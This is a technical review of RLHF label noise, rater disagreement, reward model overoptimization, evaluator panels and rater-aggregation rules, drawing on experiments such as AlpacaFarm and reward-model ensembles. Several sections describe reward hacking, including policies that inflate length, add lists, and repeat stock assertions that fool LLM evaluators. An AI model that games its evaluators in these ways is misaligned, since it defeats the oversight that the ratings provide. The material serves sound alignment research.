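Slips and choices between responses a rater likes almost equally are the most likely to act as random noise. In the three-day retest, raters repeated their slight preferences only somewhat more often than chance. Such labels mostly cancel out when a reward model learns from many pairs, unless something in the responses biases the choices in one direction.

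Averaging over many raters cancels their lasting differences in taste but leaves the population's mean taste, which an optimizer can learn. Length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, but they cite earlier findings that raters favour longer responses overall. Suppose 60% of raters always choose the longer response and 40% always choose the shorter one. Two raters then agree only 52% of the time, and kappa is 0.04 if the order of the responses is random. The labels look almost random, but the reward model still learns to give the longer response 0.4 extra points.

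InstructGPT's reward models also seem to have learned mostly what raters had in common. The team divided its labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% by labelers in the group left out.

Whether raters disagree because of noise or because their preferences differ matters when the policy can recognize its rater. If every rater chooses the longer response 60% of the time, the policy can win at most 60% of these comparisons, because each choice is partly random. If 60% of raters always choose the longer response and 40% always choose the shorter one, the policy can win all of them by giving each rater the length they prefer.

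## Do noisy labels make overoptimization worse?

If a random quarter of all labels are flipped, a reward model can still learn the right ranking given enough labels. But when labels are limited, the flips make the reward model less accurate, and optimizing against it can start to lower the true quality of the outputs sooner.

### The AlpacaFarm experiments

Dubois and colleagues came across this effect in 2023 while building AlpacaFarm, their simulator of human raters. They first had GPT-4 compare responses using a single fixed prompt. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But models trained on its labels behaved differently from models trained on human labels.

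They therefore built a less consistent panel of 13 simulated raters. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, all with varied prompts and examples. For training, they also replaced a random half of the panel's labels with coin tosses, which reversed a quarter of all labels. They measured each source's variability by how often one rating differed from the majority of three others.

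| Source of labels | Share of ratings that differ from the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated raters, no flips | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated raters, a quarter of labels flipped | 0.43 |

They then collected labels on about 10,000 pairs of responses, trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model, and optimized policies against them. They measured quality by how often the optimized answers beat Davinci003's. With human labels and with the noisy panel's labels, the win rate rose at first, then fell as the reward model's score kept rising. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 sampling also looked much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels.

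A further experiment used best-of-n sampling and simulated judges to separate the effect of flips from that of differences between raters. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from the single prompt or from all 13 raters. Flipping some of the single prompt's labels seemed enough to cause a decline, though the decline was strongest with both flips and varied raters. Dubois and colleagues also compared flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. The lowest rate that caused a decline was 25%, and overoptimization generally worsened as the rate rose.

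This is good evidence that flipping labels made overoptimization worse in their setup, but the flips may have done so only by reducing the information in the labels. When raters are nearly evenly split, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are about as informative as 2,500 clean ones, and with 35% flipped, they are about as informative as 900. The experiment kept the number of labels fixed, so a smaller clean dataset might have produced the same decline.

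### What people thought of the trained models

Dubois and colleagues also had people compare the PPO-trained models' answers with Davinci003's.

| Labels used in training | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Each win rate comes from 805 instructions, so its standard error is nearly 2 percentage points. The difference between 43% and 44% could easily be chance, but the difference between 43% and 50% probably isn't.

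Noise probably doesn't explain the poor result of the model trained on the simulated panel, because human labels varied almost as much as the panel's and produced the best model. PPO training on the panel's noisy labels also raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when the simulated raters judged the answers without flips. The model had apparently learned what the simulated raters liked, which differed from what people liked. Dubois and colleagues also used a divergence penalty ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones. The flip-rate experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of noise than these human win rates are.

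### How random flips become lasting errors

A randomly flipped label can have a permanent effect on the reward model. Suppose 100 flaws each appear in only five labelled pairs, and careful raters always choose the response without the flaw. With clean labels, the reward model learns to penalize all 100 flaws. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least three of a flaw's five labels favour the flawed response, so the reward model would learn to reward about ten of the flaws.

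If the reward model matched the observed win rates exactly, a flaw that won three of its five comparisons would add 0.41 points to a response's score, and one that won four would add 1.39 points. A policy trained against this model would learn to produce those flaws more often. If each flaw had appeared in 500 pairs, the flipped labels would almost never outnumber the correct ones. Real reward models share parameters between features, which averages out some of these errors, but rare features still get little correction.

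*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on artificial problems with known reward functions. Making the comparisons in the training data progressively more ambiguous raised the regret (how far the learned model's choices fall short of the best possible ones) and made it vary more from run to run.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Best-of-n sampling shows how much these errors matter. Suppose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

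The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winning score averages 3.24 · √(1 + s²). Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores, and on average it accounts for the same share of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality is therefore

3.24 / √(1 + s²)

The true quality of the highest-scoring response averages 2.90 when s is 0.5 and 2.29 when s is 1. When s is 1, its score averages 4.58, and half of that is error. The reward model's errors are no larger for the thousand responses than for any others, but selecting the highest score favours responses with positive errors.

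Errors of this kind make optimization less effective but not harmful. For any fixed s, expected quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if quality and error are independent and both are normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score, so quality can fall only if the errors are of another kind.

A reward model's errors could be rare but very large. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical reward model that overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points and scores all the others perfectly.

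| Errors in the score | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality, best of 10 | Quality, best of 100 | Quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Bell curve, s = 0.5 | 85% | 1.38 | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| Bell curve, s = 1 | 75% | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| One response in 1,000 overrated by 10 | 99.9% | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.37 |

An overrated response beats every accurately scored one, even though its quality is average. A sample of 100 includes an overrated response about 10% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, so drawing more responses eventually makes the result worse. These errors have a standard deviation of only 0.32, smaller than that of either set of bell-curve errors. Label flips could cause errors like these if they train the reward model to give high scores to a few rare flaws.

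Systematic errors can also lower quality, even when the labels are clean. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in their experiments came from failures of this kind, in which optimization produces responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

AlpacaFarm's answers also changed in length, but differently with simulated and human labels. PPO on noisy simulated labels lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to 638 after 20 steps and 863 after 80. With human labels, the average fell from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200. Growing length could have contributed to the decline with simulated labels, but it can't explain the later decline with human labels.

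### Overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels

Gao and colleagues' labels contained no noise, because their gold model always chose the response to which it gave the higher score. They still found overoptimization. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

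Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the harm grows. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the labels have the same problem. The reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

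The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, at n ≈ 1,400. If noise raised β to 0.25, the peak score would fall to 1.00, at n ≈ 150. Gao and colleagues associate independent, normally distributed errors with a lower α, and failures on unfamiliar responses with β. The early decline in AlpacaFarm looks like the effect of a higher β, but Dubois and colleagues did not fit these formulas to their results.

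In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training reward models on fewer comparisons lowered gold scores and worsened overoptimization, much as flipping labels did in AlpacaFarm. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not help. This supports the idea that flipped labels do much of their harm by reducing the dataset's effective size.

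Larger reward models also had a lower β. The largest that Gao and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion. AlpacaFarm's reward models might therefore also have caused a decline when trained on clean labels, but at a larger n than Dubois and colleagues tested. If so, noise made the decline start at a smaller n but wasn't its only cause.

### Why accuracy seems to withstand noise

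Another experiment seems to contradict AlpacaFarm. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, but their figures show a moderate loss before that point. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. At that rate, a reward model that was 70% accurate would fall to 55%, when guessing would give 50%.

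*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar loss. It trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with half of the labels made arbitrary, the same share that Dubois and colleagues replaced with coin tosses. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With all labels arbitrary, it was 53.2%, close to guessing.

Noise affected the reward models' confidence more than their choices. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but often stayed on the correct side of it. The models' confidence also became more realistic. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results from 0.183 to 0.086.

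Overoptimization can be harder to see when label flips make the reward model less confident. The flips shrink the differences between its scores, so a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model may stop closer to it, before quality begins to fall. Smaller differences don't limit best-of-n sampling in this way, because it depends only on how the responses rank. Dubois and colleagues compared flip rates using best-of-n, which may have made the decline easier to see.

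The accuracy results don't contradict AlpacaFarm, because accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicts what happens under strong optimization. In the earlier calculation, the reward model that ranked 99.9% of pairs correctly was the only one whose best-of-1,000 response was worse than its best-of-100 response. Shen and colleagues didn't optimize a policy, so their reward models might have caused overoptimization too.

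### Newer experiments with noisy labels

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues tested clean and noisy labels on up to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled each noisy label using the Bradley-Terry formula on the gold model's scores, and 33.6% of these labels differed from the clean ones. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that any n up to 8,192 achieved. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons for both clean and noisy labels.

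The formula fitted the noisy results slightly less well, and the team suggests that noise needs more data to average out. In their theoretical model, the loss caused by noise shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. If flipping a quarter of the labels makes 10,000 of them worth 2,500 clean ones, their formula implies that the peak is about 8% lower and that the developer should allow about 1.4 fewer units of divergence. For best-of-n, that means drawing roughly a quarter as many responses. By this estimate, noise does little harm if the developer stops at the right point, but a developer who ignores it will optimize too far.

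Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with AlpacaFarm. The highest score reached doesn't measure how quickly the score falls afterwards. The noise was also milder than noise that flips 33.6% of all comparisons at random, because it mostly affected close ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the label flips half the time for a pair with equal scores, but only 5% of the time for a pair three points apart. AlpacaFarm flipped obvious and close comparisons equally often.

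Pan and colleagues tested whether removing suspicious labels helps. After they flipped labels in three datasets, ordinary training produced less accurate reward models than any method designed to handle noise. Their own method compares each label with the labels of similar responses and ignores the labels that fit worst. When they then trained policies on the safety dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

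They attribute the lower scores under ordinary training to reward hacking. However, they didn't train a comparison policy on clean labels or track quality as optimization continued, so the scores may instead be lower because the reward model was less informative from the start. Their method would also probably miss mistakes that most raters share, since those don't conflict with the labels of similar responses.

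### Rating a policy live

All of these policy experiments optimized against a fixed reward model. Noise would have a different effect if people rated each response as the policy produced it.

Suppose people prefer a style of answer only 40% of the time. If the reward model learns about this style from ten labels, there is a 17% chance that at least six of them favour it. The reward model will then reward the style every time, and the policy will use it more and more, with no new labels to correct the mistake. If people instead rate the policy's answers as it trains, using the style more often produces more ratings of it. After 1,000 ratings, there is practically no chance that most of them favour the style.

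With live ratings, noise slows training but doesn't give the policy a lasting error to exploit. Fresh randomness in a classifier similarly slows an averaging attack without changing the attack's target. The policy can still exploit errors that raters share, and may find them more easily because it can try new responses on the raters themselves.

Live rating also takes far more work. A full PPO run in AlpacaFarm produced about 200,000 responses, twenty times the number of comparisons Dubois and colleagues collected. At the 25 cents they paid per comparison, rating every response would have cost about $50,000. A cheaper compromise is to pause training occasionally, collect labels on the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model.

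Gao and colleagues estimate what this would achieve if the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds:

R = d(α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 4, the gold score would be 1.23 after one long round and 4.00 after four short ones. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, but they didn't test it. The extra rounds also wouldn't restore the gain lost to ordinary random errors, because each new reward model has errors of its own.

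## Does adding evaluators help when they share errors?

A developer can average the ratings of several evaluators, which may be people, language models that judge in people's place, or reward models. Averaging doesn't remove the errors they share, so the benefit of adding evaluators depends on how much their errors overlap.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose that J evaluators score the same set of responses. Each evaluator's errors average zero over these responses and have variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ on average. Squaring the sum of the J errors gives J squared terms that average σ² and J(J − 1) cross terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

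σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With independent evaluators, this would be σ²/J. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as the panel's:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

However many evaluators the developer adds, this number stays below 1/ρ.

| Evaluators | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
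| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared error c and an independent part, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from c. When ρ is 0.5, averaging even an infinite panel only halves the error variance, because the shared half remains.

### What a search can gain from the panel's errors

Optimization favours responses that the panel overrates, so the largest errors matter more than typical ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, limit how large these can be. Let v be the variance of the panel's mean error. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest error among K candidate responses averages at most

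√(2v · ln K)

The proof shows that the average is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2 for any positive λ. Choosing λ = √(2 ln K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula. The table applies the formula to 1,000 candidates with σ = 1.

| Evaluators | Limit if ρ = 0.5 | Limit if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

With ρ at 0.5, going from 4 evaluators to 100 lowers the limit by only 0.3, and a larger search easily cancels that benefit. The limit is the same for four such evaluators and 63,000 candidates as for one evaluator and 1,000 candidates. If the four evaluators were independent, it would take a trillion candidates to reach that limit.

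Afrin and Shihab also show that the panel's favourite candidate is, on average, worse than the truly best one by at most twice this limit. The result extends to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors on each new candidate remain as well behaved as before. Training can violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses unlike those on which the developer measured the errors.

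### Why disagreement can't reveal shared error

Evaluators disagree about a response because of the independent parts of their errors. The shared error raises or lowers all their scores equally, so it creates no disagreement. If u is the independent part, then

variance of the panel's mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the evaluators' scores for the same response. Here are two hypothetical panels of five:

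| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome panel | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Harmonious panel | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

One panel's raters disagree only a twentieth as much as the other's, but their mean error has twice the variance. This can happen because disagreement measures the errors that differ between raters, which averaging mostly removes.

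No other calculation from the scores can reveal the shared error either. Suppose a panel gives one response an average of 7 and another an average of 5. Their true qualities might be 7 and 5, or both might be 6, with every evaluator overrating the first and underrating the second by one point. Every individual score would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this generally by showing that the scores don't change if you add any amount to a response's quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error on that response.

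A developer therefore needs outside information, such as answers known to be correct. If the developer uses another judge as the standard, that judge's own errors look like errors shared by the panel. For example, if the judge underrates a response by one point, every member of the panel appears to overrate it by one point. Two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidates for this role from different model families. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality.

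### How much language-model judges overlap

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlap among nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the majority.

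The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94% of pairs. The actual panel was right on 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

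Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. The models called far more pairs contradictory than people did, perhaps because they applied a stricter definition. But the overlap was just as large on RewardBench, where the models picked the better of two responses and each pair had a fixed right answer. There, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

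Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs were all models from different families. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors overlap more. Kohli also tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

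### Choosing answers with a panel

Afrin and Shihab tested how well panels of judges select responses. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem in a sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Five judges scored the answers, and Afrin and Shihab compared every possible panel of one to five judges on 120 test problems.

The full panel picked a correct answer slightly more often than a single judge did, by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated, by 0.107 points on the judges' common scale.

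The team also compared the plain mean with five other ways to combine the judges' scores, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and using weights based on the judges' error correlations. Using the mean, the panel picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems, though 44 had at least one correct answer to choose from. Using the other rules, it picked a correct answer on 9 to 13 problems. None was reliably better than the mean, but with so few successes the test could have missed a modest advantage.

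In an earlier test, four reward models had an effective number of about 1.5. That estimate may be too low because it used another reward model as the standard of quality, and that model's own errors would have looked like errors the four shared. Measuring the errors well enough for a guarantee also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that does not assume normally distributed errors, but it was too loose to be useful when estimated from 80 problems. They calculate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

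### Ensembles of reward models

A developer with only one set of labels can still train several reward models on it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model in place of people to produce the labels, then reversed a quarter of them. The five models differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data.

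The team compared three ways of combining the scores. Mean optimization uses the average, and worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

mean score − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four models correctly give a poor response 1 point, but the fifth gives it 6. All five give an honest response 1.5. The poor response wins under the mean, 2.0 to 1.5. It loses under the worst-case rule, 1.0 to 1.5, and also under the uncertainty penalty with λ = 0.5, which lowers its score to zero. But if all five models gave the poor response 6 points, it would win under every rule.

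With best-of-n sampling and reversed labels, quality eventually fell when the reward models' scores were averaged, but not under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 draws. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on divergence from the starting model to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Using more than four or five reward models improved performance little.

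The success of the cautious rules suggests that many of the exploitable errors depended on the random details of training rather than on the reversed labels, which were the same for all five models. But Coste and colleagues defined quality as the stand-in's score, so the experiment had no equivalent of an error that all human raters make.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They built ensembles of five reward models with up to 3 billion parameters each. In some ensembles, all members started from the same pretrained language model. In others, each started from a model pretrained with a different random seed, which made their errors more varied. The team used single reward models and ensembles to select from sampled summaries. A larger reward model rated the selected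 summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for single models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining.

Even the separately pretrained ensembles left some exploits intact during reinforcement learning:

| What the reward models measured | How the policy's responses changed |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | About 50% contained lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the training data |
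| Summary quality | Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the source text |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

These changes came from errors that all the members shared. Some may have begun with the raters, who slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Optimization then increased length and copying far beyond anything in the labeled data. The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were about as common in the responses raters preferred as in the ones they rejected.

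Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models often disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can make the same mistake about responses far from their training data. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't discourage responses that exploit those shared mistakes. In their tests, taking the lowest score generally did worse than other ways of combining scores, and subtracting a measure of disagreement made little difference. Ensembles help when the members have separate weaknesses, as in a stochastic ensemble of classifiers. But an ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that the raters share, because every member learns it from the labels.

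### When training continues against a panel

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel in a much longer training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve GSM8K problems. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

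At first, the model being trained also served as the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued well past this point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model's solutions became formulaic. It repeated the final answer many times or asserted that this answer was the only logical conclusion.

The team then added fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo as evaluators and averaged the rewards from all four. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training as the reward rose. The model had again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

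Averaging log probabilities makes it hard for an exploit to succeed if even one evaluator gives "Yes" a very low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 31%. The exploits probably succeeded because they worked at least partly on every evaluator.

Known answers helped more than extra evaluators. In a version with a single evaluator, the team showed the evaluator the correct answers to some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw 10% of the answers and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the evaluators' scores can replace this kind of outside information.

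Rentschler and Roberts compare their panel to a poll, which can reduce noise but can't eliminate a bias that people share. They didn't test human evaluators, though.

### What carries over to human raters

The formula for the effective number also applies to people, but the correlations measured among models may not. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The formula then gives an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 measured among models on the same datasets.

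This comparison probably makes people look too independent. Kohli treated the labelers as interchangeable and drew labels at random from everyone's answers to each item, so the estimated correlation arises only because some items divide people more than others. The calculation also defines the majority's answer as correct, so if 90 of 100 people make the same mistake, it counts the other 10 as wrong.

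In Wen and colleagues' experiment, most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained models, which is better evidence that people share exploitable errors. But the experiment didn't measure how correlated the evaluators' errors were, so we can't use it to calculate the effective number of independent evaluators in a human panel.

Working conditions could add to the errors raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, but have not tested, that strained raters come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose raters would normally choose the comforting response 50% of the time, but 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose it. The overall probability then rises to 53%, and a reward model that learns this probability raises the comforting response's reward by 0.12. With τ at 0.1, optimizing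 against that reward model multiplies the odds of producing the comforting response by 3.3.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would leave the 3-point shift unchanged. The formula for the effective number covers only errors that average zero, so it doesn't include a shift like this.

Shared conditions could also make raters' errors correlated. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. They are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The same 1,000 people in 50 unrelated groups of 20 would be equivalent to about 345. Recruiting from more groups can therefore help more than enlarging the existing ones, provided the groups don't all share the same error.

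These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label data for RLHF. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it doesn't establish that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, and that this affects trained models mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness. Outside researchers could look for these effects in models, though other causes might produce them too. Testing whether raters' preferences change with exposure requires records of individual raters' work, which aren't public.

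## Which rules for combining raters make exploits harder to reward?

Hiring more raters doesn't remove the error they share, but a developer can also change the rule for combining their judgments. The table compares what a reward model would learn under five rules in the earlier case, where 30% of raters choose an exploit over an honest answer 95% of the time and the other 70% choose it 40% of the time. The last column assumes that 10% of the starting model's answers contain the exploit, that τ is 0.5 and that the answers are otherwise equally good.

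| What the reward model learns to predict | How often the exploit wins | Answers with the exploit after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of one random rater | 56.5% | 16% |
| The majority choice of 3 random raters | 59.7% | 20% |
| The majority choice of 101 random raters | 91% | 91% |
| A random rater's settled preference | 30% | 2% |
| The choices of the group that likes the exploit least | 40% | 5% |

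Rules that count votes from random raters reward the exploit, while rules that distinguish between raters or groups penalize it.

### Counting votes and counting raters

A random rater chooses the exploit with probability p = 0.565, so a majority of three random raters chooses it with probability p²(3 − 2p), or 0.597. Larger panels are even more likely to choose it because chance is less likely to overturn its small lead.

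Coyne mentions Condorcet-style reasoning as a possible defense of majority labels on factual questions. Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if its members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. In the example of whether muscle can turn into fat, a random vote is right only 43.5% of the time, so the same theorem implies that the majority of a large panel is almost certainly wrong.

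Let P_j be the probability that rater j chooses the exploit. The exploit wins a majority of votes if the average P_j exceeds one half, and it wins a majority of raters if P_j exceeds one half for more than half of them. The susceptible 30% can decide the majority of votes because they choose the exploit much more consistently than the others reject it, but they can't decide the majority of raters because that rule counts each person's usual choice equally.

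Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every rater's label. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the majority-trained model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label. On pairs that most raters considered tied, the figures were 66% and 58%. Majority labels therefore made the model more confident even when raters had no clear favourite. Training on every label avoids this inflated confidence, but it still rewards an exploit that wins 56.5% of labels.

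No analysis of pooled labels can recover the count of raters, because the labels would look the same if every rater chose the exploit 56.5% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which voting rules a developer can compute from pooled proportions. These include Borda count, the Copeland rule, and the maximin rule, which ranks a response by its worst result against any rival. All three pick the exploit when there is only one exploit and one honest answer to rank. A rule that counts only raters' first choices among three or more responses can't be computed from pooled proportions alone, because it depends on each person's ranking.

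### Finding settled preferences

One way to find settled preferences is to ask each rater about the same pair several times and count only their most frequent choice. If each rater's repeated judgments are independent, the exploit's share of the count falls slowly as the number of repeats grows.

| Judgments per rater | Raters counted as preferring the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% |
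| 5 | 52.2% |
| 7 | 50.3% |
| 9 | 48.7% |
| 25 | 40.8% |

The exploit keeps its majority until each rater has judged the pair nine times. Even after 25 judgments each, 15% of the raters who prefer the honest answer have chosen the exploit more often, because their preference is slight.

If the same exploit appears in several different pairs, a rater's judgments of those pairs can replace repeated judgments of one pair. A developer who knew the two groups' probabilities could put about 99% of raters in the right group after ten such pairs. The developer would also need to know which rater gave each label and which responses contain the exploit.

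Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person chooses, and fits the person's related attitudes. They recommend excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no real preference. They also say developers can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as choosing one response 75% of the time in different contexts.

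However, excluding raters who have no preference could help the exploit. Suppose again that three quarters of the non-susceptible raters choose at random and the rest choose the exploit only 10% of the time. Removing the random raters would raise the exploit's share of labels from 56.5% to 64%, and 30 of the remaining raters would prefer the exploit while 17.5 would prefer the honest answer. Repeated ratings therefore protect against the exploit only if most raters prefer the honest answer, however slightly.

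### Penalizing responses that divide raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which doesn't require rater identities. Instead of a single score, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing y over y′ is

Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y′)²))

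where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Either model can learn that a response has a wide spread if it often beats strong rivals but also often loses to weak ones.

A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low point in the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ when the distribution is normal, and tested it on the labels that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. GPT-3.5 provided half of these labels, judging responses by whichever criterion the original raters hadn't used, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied.

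| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Of the 187 jailbreak prompts in the test, the cautious normal version got only 9 more right than the ordinary model did, and the ten-score version got 22 more right. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked existing responses without training a policy. Optimizing a policy against the cautious scores might have found other responses whose cautious scores are too high.

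The method did detect the mixture of criteria. In the normal version, differences between responses' mean scores explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture.

In the 30% case, the result depends on which answer has the wider spread. Winning 56.5% of labels gives the exploit a slightly higher mean. If answers are scored by their first percentile, the exploit loses when its spread is more than about 11% wider than the honest answer's. But people who share the misconception may strongly dislike being corrected. If this gives the honest answer the wider spread, scoring by the first percentile increases the exploit's lead. Comparisons with other responses determine which answer gets the wider spread.

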